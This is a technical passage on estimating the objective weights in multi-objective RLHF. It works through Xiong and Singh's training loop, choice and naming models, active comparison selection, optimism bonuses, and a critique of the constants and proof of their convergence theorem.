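Now suppose that y₁ is better on both objectives. The naming probability does not change, because it depends only on the sizes of the gaps. The choice probability becomes σ(αX₁ + (1 − α)X₂), and its information about α is p(1 − p)(X₁ − X₂)², with p now the probability of choosing y₁. When the gaps are equal, this information is zero. At α = 0.5, the information per answer is:

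| Gap on objective 1 | Gap on objective 2 | Overall choice | Named objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | −1 | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.42 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4.00 |

A hundred answers give a standard error of 0.05 if each has information 4, and about 0.15 if each has information 0.42. Asking people to name objectives therefore helps most when responses that score well on one objective tend to score well on the others, provided that people name objectives as the model assumes.

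The naming model has a weakness when there are three or more objectives. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, criticised conditional logit for its "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which means that the ratio between the probabilities of two options never depends on what other options are available. Suppose half of the people name helpfulness and half name harmlessness, and the developer adds "safety" to the list, with the same weighted gap as harmlessness. The model now predicts that a third of people will name each objective. Real people would presumably still name helpfulness about half the time, since safety is almost the same as harmlessness. Overall choices avoid this problem because people choose between only two responses, although two near-identical objectives would still be collinear in the regression.

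A person's overall choice and the feature they name can also be combined. Basu, Singhal and Dragan did this for driving styles in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), seven years before Xiong and Singh's paper. People watched two simulated drives, chose the one they preferred, and named the feature "most responsible for the difference in your preference", such as speed or distance from other cars. This wording avoids the ambiguity of asking for the "greatest difference". The model for the named feature has the same formula as Xiong and Singh's, with an added consistency parameter.

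Ten students each answered 20 questions that asked only for a choice and 20 that asked for both. They then compared the resulting driving styles in ten new situations, and 74% of the time they chose the style fitted from the questions that asked for both. The study was small, and it used the same number of questions for each method, even though those asking for both took more effort.

In a pilot, Basu and colleagues also found that people's overall choices were more consistent when they had to name a feature as well, with an average scale of 5.65 against 1.6. For closely matched pairs, information grows with the square of the scale, so each choice would be about twelve times as informative. But the algorithm had selected different pairs for the combined questions. These pairs differed on only a few features and may have been easier to judge.

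Basu and colleagues treat the two answers as independent once the weights are known. On that assumption, someone who gives both answers in the first row of the table provides information of 8 instead of 4. This seems optimistic, because a person who has just named helpfulness will probably choose the more helpful response, in which case the second answer adds little.

### Choosing informative comparisons

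Two randomly sampled responses often barely differ, or one is better on every objective. A developer can instead sample several responses to each prompt, use the reward models to calculate the gap on each objective for every pair, and show people only the most informative pairs. With two objectives, the most informative pairs have large gaps in opposite directions that nearly cancel in the weighted total. Whether they cancel depends on the unknown weights, so the developer has to start with a guess at the weights and update it as answers arrive. The method also relies on the calculated gaps, which may be large only because a reward model is wrong.

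With more objectives, each pair contributes a matrix of information, and the developer needs a single number to rank the pairs. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies criteria from the statistical theory of experimental design to reward models for language models. D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the region of plausible parameter values. A-optimal design minimises the sum of the variances of the parameter estimates. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) fixes the number of comparisons and optimises the distribution of pairs from which to draw them.

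Choosing pairs whose outcome is hard to predict is not enough. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents an influential method for teaching a simulated car to drive. The system keeps a probability for each possible weight vector. After every answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The "volume removed" is the probability lost before rescaling, and the system picks questions that remove as much as possible. It learned faster than methods that did not choose their questions.

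Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found that this criterion is flawed because two identical options maximise it. Every weight vector gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer removes half of the total, which is the most a two-option question can remove on average. Rescaling then restores the probabilities the system started with. Bıyık and colleagues argue that the method worked in practice because the search usually settled on other questions. Uncertainty sampling, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes as a common way to pick pairs for language models, has a similar weakness. It selects the pairs for which the reward model's predictions are least certain, and these include pairs of nearly identical responses.

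Bıyık and colleagues instead maximise the expected information gain, which is the system's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's. For identical options, both uncertainties are one bit, so the gain is zero. Suppose the weights are equally likely to be (0.8, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.8), with τ = 1. The car pair has an expected gain of 0.09 bits, because people with either set of weights would often choose the option that scores lower under their own weights. A pair with gaps four times as large has a gain of 0.66 bits. In simulations and a user study, this criterion produced easier questions and faster learning. It also gives a natural stopping rule, which is to stop when the expected gain from the best remaining question is too small to justify asking it.

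Hwang and colleagues make the differences clearer by asking people to compare groups of robot routes, each group produced under one set of weights. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights. In their human evaluation, comparing groups was 17.8% more effective than comparing single routes. A developer could do the same with several responses from each of two language models trained under different weights.

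Shao and colleagues also have users compare whole policies, but they replace the regression with a binary search. They assume a user answers correctly whenever two policies differ in value by more than a small threshold ε, and otherwise reports no difference. Suppose policy P has average scores of (4, 1) and policy Q has (1, 3). The user compares Q with a mixture that follows P some of the time and otherwise does nothing, scoring zero. Each answer halves the range of possible mixtures, until the user can't tell the two apart. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, P is worth 3.4 and Q is worth 1.4, so the search ends near a mixture that follows P 41% of the time. Solving 0.41(4w₁ + w₂) = w₁ + 3w₂ gives a w₁ about four times w₂.

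With k objectives, this takes on the order of k log(k/ε) questions, so a threshold ten times smaller adds only three or four questions per objective. In logistic regression, halving the standard error takes four times as many answers. The saving comes from assuming that people make no random errors above the threshold. One mistake early in the search would send it into the wrong half of the range, so the developer would have to repeat questions to guard against that.

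## The training loop that re-estimates the weights

A developer can collect either kind of answer before training starts and fit the weights once. Xiong and Singh's Algorithm 4 instead refits them in every round of training. In each round, people judge responses from the current model, and the developer uses their answers to update the reward models, the weights and the goal of the next round. The algorithm uses reported objectives. A developer could use the regression on overall choices instead, but would then need separate comparisons on each objective to train the reward models.

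### One round

Round t has eight steps:

1. Fit a reward model for each objective by maximum likelihood, using all the comparisons so far.
2. Calculate the reward gaps from these models and fit a new weight estimate α̂^t to the reported objectives.
3. Average it with the earlier estimates: α^t = ((t−1)/t) α^(t−1) + α̂^t/t.
4. Use α^t to rebuild the target set, which contains the average scores that would be good enough.
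5. Fit the reward models again, this time with a bonus for optimism, and train the language model on a weighted sum of them. The weights in this sum come from step 8 of the previous round.
6. Generate two responses to a new prompt, ask people for the reported objective and the better response on it, and add the answers to the data.
7. Estimate the model's average score on each objective and average it with the scores from earlier rounds.
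8. Find the direction from this running average to the nearest point of the target set.

After T rounds the algorithm returns a mixture of the T trained models, which picks one of them at random for each response.

The loop has two kinds of weights, whose values can be very different. The importance weights α^t estimate how much people care about each objective. The weights in step 5, called training weights below, determine what the model is trained on next.

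In the first round there are no answers, so every weight vector fits equally well and α̂¹ is arbitrary. This does little harm, because by round t its share of the average is only 1/t. Algorithm 4 doesn't specify the first training weights, but equal weights are a natural choice. The pseudocode omits the factor 1/t on the new scores in step 7, though the proofs use an ordinary average. As written, the loop retrains a language model after every pair of responses, so in practice a developer would collect a batch of comparisons in each round.

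### The target set and the direction

The target set applies the aggregation formula to the model's average scores. For a threshold c, it contains every vector z of non-negative scores with

(Σ α_i z_i^p)^(1/p) ≥ c.

Each z_i is the average reward on objective i minus the KL penalty. The developer supplies p and c, and the loop estimates only the weights.

With two objectives, each model is a point on a plot with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis. The target set is the region above and to the right of a boundary. At p = 1 the boundary is a straight line, which is steeper when helpfulness has more weight. As p falls, the boundary becomes a curve that bulges towards the origin, and as p → −∞ it becomes a right-angled corner at (c, c).

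The direction is an arrow from the running average to the nearest point of the set. Dividing its components by their sum gives the training weights. Suppose the running average is 3 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, and the threshold is 3. The training weights on helpfulness and harmlessness are then:

| Aggregation exponent | Importance weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Importance weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
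| p = 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| p = −1 | 0.32 and 0.68 | 0.47 and 0.53 |
| p → −∞ | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

At p = 1 the training weights equal the importance weights, because the shortest path to the line α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ = c is perpendicular to the line, and so is the vector α. The loop then reduces to ordinary training on a weighted sum, with weights that change as answers arrive. The threshold has to be higher than any model can reach, because a running average inside the set is at distance zero from it, so there is no direction in which to move it.

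At p = −1, the training weights shift towards harmlessness because its score lags behind the others. As p → −∞, each objective's training weight becomes proportional to how far its score falls short of the threshold. Only harmlessness falls short here, so it gets all the weight. In this limit the importance weights have no effect, provided none is zero, so there is no reason to estimate them.

Using directions saves computation. When p is not 1, there is no simple formula for the total's best policy in terms of the best policies for each objective. For a weighted sum, the best policy is the same weighted product of single-objective policies that MPO uses. Once a developer has those policies, changing the direction takes almost no computation.

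The idea goes back to David Blackwell's 1956 work on repeated games with several kinds of payoff. Blackwell proved that a player can bring the average payoff to a convex target set if, in every direction, some strategy gets at least as far as the set's near edge. *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to tasks with many steps, such as driving a car while balancing speed, safety and comfort. Xiong and Singh adapted its method. The target need not be reachable, because the guarantees can be stated relative to the closest point that any policy attains.

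Because the method works with averages, it can meet a target without producing a single balanced response. The three models from earlier have average scores of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5). Suppose p → −∞ and the threshold is 2. If the first round produces the (4, 0) model, the direction points entirely towards harmlessness, and the second round produces the (0, 4) model. The running average is then (2, 2), which meets the target, while the (1.5, 1.5) model would have missed it. But if each response from the first two models scores the same as its model's average, every response users get scores zero on one of the objectives. A developer who wants each response to be balanced has to apply the formula to individual responses instead.

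The theory also assumes that each round finds the best policy for its direction. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that training a neural network with a learned reward does not satisfy this assumption, so Blackwell's guarantee does not directly apply to language models.

### Averaging the weight estimates

Each α̂^t already uses every answer since the first round, so averaging the estimates adds no information. Its purpose is to keep the target set from jumping. The formula in step 3 gives

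α^t − α^(t−1) = (α̂^t − α^(t−1)) / t.

Two weights between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so no weight changes by more than 1/t in round t. For example, if the average after nine rounds is (0.7, 0.3) and the tenth estimate is (0.2, 0.8), the new average is (0.65, 0.35).

Averaging the weights matters because the running average of the scores changes more slowly with each round. By round 100, a new model contributes only a hundredth of that average, so if the target set jumped, the average would need many rounds to catch up. Averaging the weights makes the target set slow down at the same rate as the average score.

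The average counts early estimates as much as later ones, even though the early ones are based on fewer answers. If the error of α̂^t falls in proportion to 1/√t, the error of the average can be about twice that of the latest estimate. A developer who wants to report the weights as well as train with them might prefer the latest estimate.

A small change in the weights usually causes a small change in the target set, but not always. With p = −100 and a threshold of 3, raising the harmlessness weight from 0 to 0.01 raises the lowest acceptable harmlessness score from 0 to about 2.9. Xiong and Singh's lemma on the movement of the set would allow almost no change here, because its proof assumes that z^p is largest at the top of the score range, which is false when p is negative. But once an objective's weight has been positive, its average stays positive, so a jump from exactly zero can happen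 only once for each objective.

### Why the loop keeps two reward estimates

A language model that always follows its current reward estimates may never try a good response that it has wrongly scored low. The standard remedy is to calculate a confidence interval for each reward and act as if the top of the interval were true. For large neural networks such intervals are extremely difficult to construct. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid them by adding a bonus to the likelihood. Xiong and Singh use the same idea in step 5, where they choose the reward models that maximise

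V(r) + η · (log-likelihood of the comparisons under r).

V(r) is the highest penalised reward that any policy could get at the current training weights if r were correct. The constant η sets how much the data count relative to the bonus.

The bonus mostly raises rewards that the data leave uncertain. Suppose two responses have each won half of their comparisons with a standard answer, one in 2 comparisons and the other in 200. Maximum likelihood estimates a reward gap of 0 between each response and the standard answer. If a simplified bonus adds 0.5 to the log-likelihood for each unit of a response's reward, the estimated gap becomes 1.10 for the response with 2 comparisons and 0.01 for the one with 200. The model will then produce the first response more often, and new comparisons will correct the estimate if it is too high.

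Adding a large enough constant to every score would make this bonus as large as you like without changing the likelihood. Cen and colleagues prevent this by fixing the average reward under a known policy, and Xiong and Singh's convention comes from this constraint. In simulations, the bonus made results slightly worse for about the first 100 rounds but better in the long run.

Step 2 uses the plain reward models from step 1, without the optimism bonus, because the bonus would distort the importance weights. In the earlier example where both gaps are 2 and 70% of people name helpfulness, the fitted weight on helpfulness is 0.71. If optimism raised the helpfulness gap to 3, the fitted weight would fall to 0.57 even though people's answers were the same. The bonus also depends on the training weights, which depend on the importance weights, so the estimate would partly depend on itself.

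The second fit may not be necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that with a KL penalty, following the plain estimates gives guarantees of the same order as optimism, and it reports comparable performance in experiments. Omitting the second fit would simplify the loop and reduce computation, but the proof does not cover a target set that moves as the weights change. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) also explains that bonuses can fail to produce optimism.

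### Groups with different weights

The loop can handle several groups at once if the developer knows which group gave each answer. Each group has its own weights, exponent and threshold, and therefore its own target set, but all groups share the reward models. Xiong and Singh treat a response's score on each objective as inherent to the response and only the weights as subjective. That is plausible for length or readability, but groups can also disagree about what counts as harmful, and no choice of weights can properly represent that disagreement.

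Xiong and Singh define two goals for combining the groups. The first, consensus, minimises the distance to the region where all the target sets overlap. Such a region always exists, because high enough scores satisfy everyone, though it may be out of reach. The second minimises a combined shortfall,

(Σ ζ_n (d_n²)^q)^(1/q), with q ≥ 1,

where d_n is the distance to group n's target set and ζ_n is the influence the developer gives that group. A higher q gives more attention to the group that is furthest from its target.

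Suppose two equally influential groups have weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), both with p = 1 and a threshold of 3, and the running average is again (3, 1). The first group's total is 2.6 and the second's is 1.4. Consensus gives training weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the same as the second group's, because the nearest point that satisfies the second group also satisfies the first. Minimising the combined shortfall gives 0.32 and 0.68 at q = 1, and 0.21 and 0.79 at q = 2.

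Under either goal, a group can gain influence by asking for a higher threshold. If the second group's threshold rose to 4, the training weights at q = 1 would shift to 0.28 and 0.72. Groups are therefore likely to exaggerate their thresholds if the developer lets them set their own.

A developer who doesn't know the groups can fit one weight vector to everyone's answers, but this hides the differences between groups. Shapira and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no group labels. It learns a collection of reward functions and requires that, for any two responses, the share of functions that score one higher matches the share of people who prefer it. This preserves disagreement but does not estimate how much each group values each objective.

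### Training on a fixed dataset

Xiong and Singh also give an offline version, Algorithm 3, for developers who cannot collect more comparisons. It takes the target sets as given, so the developer has to estimate the weights once beforehand, from a dataset that records which objective people chose to report. The loop still updates the direction in each iteration, but the weights and the target set stay the same. The paper's experiments use a version of this algorithm with seven iterations.

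Offline training subtracts the bonus instead of adding it, which makes the estimates pessimistic. No new comparisons will arrive to correct an overestimated reward, so optimistic estimates would lead the model to exploit the error. In the example above, the response with 2 comparisons would get a gap of −1.10, and the model would avoid that response.

The main drawback of the offline version is that the developer can't fill gaps in the data. The offline guarantee depends on how well the comparisons cover the relevant differences between responses, and the objective with the worst coverage limits the result. Running more iterations can't make up for missing comparisons. The same problem affects the weight of any objective on which the old responses hardly differ. In the online loop, the developer could add prompts on which the responses do differ.

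## How the weight error shrinks with more rounds

Each round of the loop adds answers, which should bring the estimated weights closer to α*. The speed is easiest to work out when the reward gaps are known. In the earlier example, both gaps are 2 and 70% of people name helpfulness. Among n people, the observed share has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), or 0.046 for 100 people. The predicted share σ(4α₁ − 2) has a slope of 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84, so an error of 0.01 in the share produces an error of about 0.012 in the weight. Dividing the standard error of the share by the slope gives the standard error of the weight:

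√(0.21 / n) / 0.84 = 1 / √(3.36 n).

The standard error of the helpfulness weight is about 0.055 after 100 answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.82. After 10,000 answers, the standard error is about 0.0055 and the interval is 0.70 to 0.72. Each additional decimal place of precision therefore takes 100 times as many answers. No unbiased estimate based on the same answers can have a smaller standard error, so 1/√n is the best rate that could be proved for this method.

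The weights are harder to estimate when there are more objectives. If all m objectives have the same weight and the same gap X, the standard error of each weight is √((m − 1)/n) / X. With ten objectives, gaps of 2 and 100 answers, the standard error is 0.15, which is more than the weight of 0.1. With the same gaps, reducing the standard error to a tenth of each weight takes 100 answers for two objectives and 22,500 for ten.

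These figures assume that all the answers reflect the same weights. If 100 people's helpfulness weights vary with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the average weight cannot fall below about 0.015, however many questions each person answers. Recruiting more people would lower this limit.

### The theorem

In the loop, the gaps are only estimates, and the current weights influence which responses people see next. Theorem B.4 in Xiong and Singh's appendix covers this harder case. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any weight after t rounds satisfies

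max_i |α_i^t − α_i*| ≤ γ⁻¹ · poly(m, e^B, e^(1/β), d, log(1/δ)) / √t,

apart from factors that grow only logarithmically. As before, α^t is the running average of the weight estimates, m the number of objectives, B the highest possible score and β the strength of the KL penalty. The other symbols are new:

- γ is a lower limit on how much responses differ on each objective, which Assumption 5.3 (below) makes precise.
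- d is the number of features in each reward model. The theorem assumes that every score is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response.
- δ is the probability that the bound fails. With a subscript, δ_i is the reward-model error on objective i, which is a different quantity.
- "poly" stands for a polynomial whose powers and coefficients the theorem leaves unstated.

The bound shrinks at the same 1/√t rate as the standard error with known gaps. It depends only weakly on the failure probability δ, since reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% raises log(1/δ) from 3.0 to 6.9.

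### From answers to weights

The proof starts with the total variation distance, for each comparison, between the fitted model's naming probabilities and the true ones. With two objectives, this is the difference between the predicted and true shares of people who name helpfulness. Lemma D.1, a standard result on maximum likelihood, bounds the sum of the squared distances over k comparisons by about 2 ln(N/δ). N is the number of noticeably different models in the search, and in the proof ln N grows roughly in proportion to m.

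The lemma holds because a model that predicts many comparisons poorly will almost certainly have a lower likelihood than the true model, so the fit will not select it.

Since the sum of squared distances hardly grows with the number of comparisons k, the average squared distance falls like 1/k and the average distance like 1/√k. For example, if the sum is at most 40, the average distance is at most 0.063 after 10,000 comparisons and 0.0063 after a million.

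These distances come partly from wrong weights and partly from wrong reward gaps. The proof subtracts a bound on the part due to the gaps, which leaves the difference the weights would cause if the gaps were exact. It then has to show that similar predictions require similar weights.

To do this, it picks the objective whose weighted gap α_i X_i has changed most between the true and fitted weights. Suppose that the fitted weight on this objective is too high. No other weighted gap can have risen by more, and because the weights sum to 1, at least one other weight must be too low. The model must therefore overestimate how often people name the chosen objective. (If the fitted weight is too low, the same argument works in reverse.) Xiong and Singh obtain

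X_i |α̂_i − α_i*| ≤ m² e^(2B) × (distance between the naming probabilities)

for every objective i.

The factor m² e^(2B) is much larger than necessary. In the example with gaps of 2, changing the helpfulness weight by 0.01 changes the predicted share by about 0.0084. With B = 2, the lowest ceiling that allows such gaps, the inequality guarantees only a change of at least 0.00009. A direct calculation for two objectives shows that a factor of 4e^B is enough, which at B = 2 is about 30 instead of 218.

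Some exponential dependence on the gaps is real, however. When one weighted gap is much larger than the others, almost everyone names the same objective, and their answers reveal little about its exact weight. The next table shows how many answers it takes to reach a standard error of 0.05 when the true weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and both gaps have the same known size:

| Gap on each objective | Share naming helpfulness | Answers needed |
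|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 1,640 |
| 2 | 77% | 140 |
| 5 | 95% | 90 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 410 |
| 15 | 99.99% | 3,600 |
| 20 | 99.9994% | 41,000 |

Larger gaps help at first because each change in the weights has more effect on the answers. Beyond a gap of about 5, the answers become nearly unanimous, which outweighs this advantage, and the number of answers needed eventually grows exponentially with the gap.

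### From sampled responses to the best policy

The inequality limits X_i times the weight error, so it doesn't limit the error in the weight of an objective on which the responses don't differ. Assumption 5.3 rules out this case. It requires the average absolute gap between a response from π*, the best policy under the true weights and rewards, and one from the reference policy π_ref to be at least γ > 0 on every objective.

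The two policies can have the same average score on an objective and still satisfy the assumption, because it concerns score gaps between individual responses. If harmlessness scores vary between 1 and 3 under both policies, the two responses in a pair will often have different scores even though the averages match. The assumption is also stronger than necessary, since the answers can still determine the weights when paired responses never differ on one objective.

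The factor γ⁻¹ in the theorem is reasonable. If both gaps in the running example fall from 2 to 1, the standard error after 100 answers nearly doubles, from 0.055 to 0.10.

People in the loop compare two responses from the current model, rather than responses from π* and π_ref, so the proof has to show that these pairs also differ enough. It uses the KL penalty, which limits how far each round's policy can move from the reference. If π* produces a certain response 20% of the time and the current model produces it 2% of the time, that response counts a tenth as much in the collected data as in Assumption 5.3. If no response is more than K times as likely under π* or π_ref as under the current model, the average gap in the collected pairs is at least γ/K². K is squared because each pair has two responses.

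Lemma D.2 sets K = e^(4/β), so the proof multiplies the weight error by e^(8/β). Putting the steps together, the part of the error in round k's estimate that comes from a limited number of answers is at most about

γ⁻¹ · e^(8/β) · m² e^(2B) · √(2 ln(N/δ) / k).

The last step averages these bounds over the rounds. The average of 1/√k from k = 1 to t is at most 2/√t, so the running average shrinks at the same rate, with a constant at most twice as large. The proof uses the linear form of the reward models to get the same rate for the part that comes from reward-model error.

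### How large the constants are

No weight can be wrong by more than 1, so a bound is informative only when it is below 1. At β = 0.1, the factor e^(8/β) is about 5 × 10³⁴. Even if every other factor equalled 1, the bound would stay above 1 for the first 10⁶⁹ rounds. But in the running example with known gaps, about 120 answers give a standard error of 0.05. The theorem therefore establishes a rate, but a developer can't use it to work out how many comparisons to buy.

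The true constant in the proof is even larger. Lemma D.2 of Xiong and Singh's preprint (last revised in February 2025) states the factor as e^(4/β), but its proof gives e^(4B/β). The version with B must be correct, because doubling both β and every reward leaves the trained policy unchanged, so only the ratio B/β can matter. For example, if β = 1, B = 10, and almost every response from the reference policy scores 10 but a rare one scores 0, training makes the rare response about 22,000 times less likely. A factor of e⁴ would allow a change of only about 55 times.

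The correction changes the factor in the theorem as follows, with B = 2:

| β | e^(8/β), as stated | e^(8B/β), corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 8.9 × 10⁶ |
| 0.5 | 8.9 × 10⁶ | 7.9 × 10¹³ |
| 0.1 | 5.5 × 10³⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁶⁹ |

The theorem's polynomial should therefore depend on e^(B/β) instead of e^(1/β). This change does not affect the 1/√t rate, because B and β stay fixed during training.

A more careful argument could reduce the exponent. If π* maximises some weighted sum of the rewards, as each round's policy does, the closed form of these policies gives e^(3B/β) for the pair. That is still about 10²⁶ when β = 0.1 and B = 2.

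A weak penalty can also make the estimate noticeably less accurate, though far less than one would expect from these numbers. Suppose the reference policy gives the two car responses equally often and the developer trains on weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the instructions' total is 1.0 higher. At β = 1, the trained model gives the instructions 73% of the time, and two samples from it differ in 39% of cases. At β = 0.1, it gives them 99.995% of the time, and only about one pair in 11,000 differs. The other pairs contain the same response twice, so comparing them gives no information about the weights. Real models can give many different responses to a prompt, including ones with similar totals but different strengths, so the problem should usually be milder.

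One of two simple ways to reduce it is to draw the second response from the reference policy. In the car example at β = 0.1, the two responses would then differ in half of the pairs. In the proof, the factor for the second response would disappear, leaving e^(4B/β).

A developer can also check the gaps directly by using the reward models to estimate the average gap on each objective in the comparisons already collected. If the true averages in those comparisons are all at least γ′, the proof works without π* or the factor e^(8B/β), with γ′ in place of γ. A weak penalty can still make γ′ very small, but the developer would see this and could choose more varied pairs.

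### A gap in the proof

The argument for Lemma D.1 relies on the true model being one of the candidates in the search. In the loop it generally isn't. Because α̂ is a plug-in estimate, every candidate uses the estimated gaps, while the true model combines α* with the true gaps.

Suppose, for instance, that every fitted helpfulness gap is 10% too large. Reproducing the true probabilities across many pairs would require dividing the helpfulness weight by 1.1 while keeping the harmlessness weight the same, so the two weights would no longer sum to 1. The true model may therefore have a higher likelihood than every candidate, and Lemma D.1 does not apply as written. The preprint applies it without addressing this.

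The proof seems repairable. The true weights α* are still among the candidates, combined with the fitted gaps. The fitted weights must have at least as high a likelihood as this combination. What remains is to bound how much log-likelihood is lost by replacing the true gaps with the fitted ones while keeping the weights at α*. On average, the loss per comparison is at most

½ · (max_i α_i* δ_i)².

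The expected log-likelihood is highest at the true gaps, where its slope is zero, so a small error lowers it roughly in proportion to the square of the error. In the running example, an error of 0.2 in the helpfulness gap lowers the expected log-likelihood by about 0.002 per comparison.

If the error stayed at 0.2, the total loss would grow from about 0.2 after 100 comparisons to about 21 after 10,000. If the error instead falls like 1/√k, it is 0.02 after 10,000 comparisons, and the total loss is still about 0.2. Because this total stays roughly constant, adding it to the 2 ln(N/δ) in Lemma D.1 doesn't change the rate.

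The rest of the proof already contains most of this repair. For each objective, it bounds the sum of δ_i² over the comparisons in which people named that objective, and the bound does not grow in proportion to k. People name each objective with probability at least 1/(m e^B), so the sum over all comparisons is larger by a factor of at most about m e^B.

The reward models depend on the same people's answers as the weights, so the count N has to include different reward models as well as different weights. This makes ln N grow roughly in proportion to m × d instead of m. The observed loss can also exceed its average by chance. These two complications should add only factors that are polynomial in quantities already in the theorem, or logarithmic in k. The rate is then still 1/√t, with a larger constant, provided that the reward models can represent the true rewards and their errors keep shrinking.

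### Avoiding exponential constants

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, report that all earlier guarantees for online RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model contain a factor that grows exponentially with R_max, the range of the reward. They consider large ranges common in practice, for example when a question has only one correct answer, which people almost always prefer.

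The cause is the flat ends of the logistic curve. Suppose two responses differ in reward by 1, and people compare each with a third response. If the third has the same reward as the worse one, the worse one wins 50% of the time and the better one wins 73% of the time. If the third is 10 points below the worse one, both win more than 99.99% of the time, and the difference between their win rates is about 8,000 times smaller, so detecting it would take an enormous number of comparisons.

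Drawing the second response from the reference policy, as suggested above for estimating weights, has a drawback. As the model improves, its responses beat the reference responses almost every time, so people's choices no longer show which of the model's own responses are best.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, solves this by updating the model that supplies the second response. It divides training into intervals and keeps this model fixed within each one. The model trained in one interval supplies the second response in the next, so the comparison gets harder as training proceeds. SE-POPO also changes the exploration bonus to favour a high predicted win rate against the fixed model instead of a high reward.

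The central lemma states that if a response's reward exceeds the comparison response's by at most 1, its reward gap to the best response is at most 20 R_max times the corresponding gap in win rate. This factor grows linearly with R_max rather than exponentially, and the full algorithm needs a number of comparisons polynomial in R_max. In experiments, the algorithm also outperformed methods with and without deliberate exploration.

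This result does not cover importance weights. SE-POPO learns from one overall reward, and its guarantee concerns how close the trained model gets to the best achievable reward. That gap can be very small even when the weights are badly estimated. Its comparisons between responses of similar overall quality would help fit weights from overall choices only if the responses also differed on the separate objectives, which the lemma does not guarantee. A similar lemma for named objectives would have to replace the factor e^(2B) in Theorem B.4, but would leave the larger factor e^(8B/β) in place.

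Shapira and colleagues describe work that more directly quantifies how much data on past decisions is needed to learn an aggregation rule from the weighted p-mean family, where p is the aggregation exponent. The data can be ordinal, such as which option ranked higher, or cardinal (numerical values). This is closer to fitting weights from overall choices than from named objectives. It also involves learning the exponent, whereas Theorem B.4 concerns only the weights.

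## How reward-model error enters the weights

The method calculates the reward gaps from fitted reward models, so errors in those models can keep the estimated weights away from α* however many answers are collected. In the running example, both true gaps are 2 and 70% of people name helpfulness, so the helpfulness weight is 0.71. If the reward model gives a helpfulness gap of 2.5, the estimate falls to 0.63 at any sample size, because the responses appear to differ more in helpfulness but the same share of people name it, which implies that they care about it less. If the reward models give a gap of 1 for both objectives, the estimate rises to 0.92.

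For a single pair of responses, two objectives and a very large number of answers, the error in the weight is exactly

α̂₁ − α₁* = (α₂* e₂ − α₁* e₁) / (X̂₁ + X̂₂),

where X̂_i is the fitted gap on objective i and e_i is the fitted gap minus the true one. An error therefore counts in proportion to its objective's weight. Overestimating the harmlessness gap by 0.5 moves the helpfulness weight only from 0.71 to 0.74, because harmlessness has the smaller weight.

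The same error distorts the weight more when the gaps are small. If both true gaps were 1 and 70% of people named helpfulness, the correct weight would be 0.92, and overestimating the helpfulness gap by 0.5 would reduce the estimate to 0.74.

### The second term of the bound

Theorem B.4 allows for these errors. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Xiong and Singh bound the weight error in round k by

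γ⁻¹ · (√(m/k) + (1/k) Σ_s Σ_i δ_i(s)).

The first term comes from the limited number of answers. The second term is the average reward-model error over past comparisons, summed over objectives. Here s runs over the earlier rounds, and δ_i(s) is the error of round k's reward model for objective i on the pair people judged in round s.

An earlier line of the proof multiplies each δ_i by the fitted weight α̂_i, much as the formula for two objectives does. Xiong and Singh then replace these weights with 1. This simplifies the algebra but hides the fact that a poor reward model does little harm when its objective has little weight.

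The constants are again very loose. The proof uses a factor of e^(2B)/m to convert errors in the gaps into errors in the naming probabilities. For two objectives and B = 2, this factor is about 27, but 1/4 is enough because the slope of the logistic curve never exceeds 1/4.

### Why refitting makes the term shrink

In the loop, the developer refits every reward model in each round. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved the lemma that bounds the remaining error. It applies to the linear reward models that Theorem B.4 assumes, with d features, fitted to n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square error in the reward gap over those n pairs is at most

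C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (s² n)),

apart from a small regularisation term. Here C is a fixed constant and s = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)) is the slope of the logistic curve at a gap of B. The slope is 0.105 at B = 2 but only 0.000045 at B = 10. Xiong and Singh describe the constant in this step as polynomial in B, although 1/s grows like e^B. The theorem is unaffected because it already contains e^B.

The lemma covers only the pairs that people compared. The fitted rewards can be badly wrong for responses that rarely appear in the data. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which always picking the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are.

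This limitation matters less for the weights, since the second term involves only past pairs. The lemma implies that the squared errors on the n pairs used to fit a reward model add up to at most a constant that does not grow with n. If that constant is 9, the average error is at most 0.3 after 100 comparisons and 0.03 after 10,000.

Xiong and Singh reach the same rate by a longer route, which also works for responses that nobody has compared yet. They bound each error by the product of two factors. One is the error in the reward model's parameters, which Zhu and colleagues' lemma controls, and the other is how unfamiliar the pair is. If u is the list of feature differences between the two responses, the unfamiliarity of the pair is

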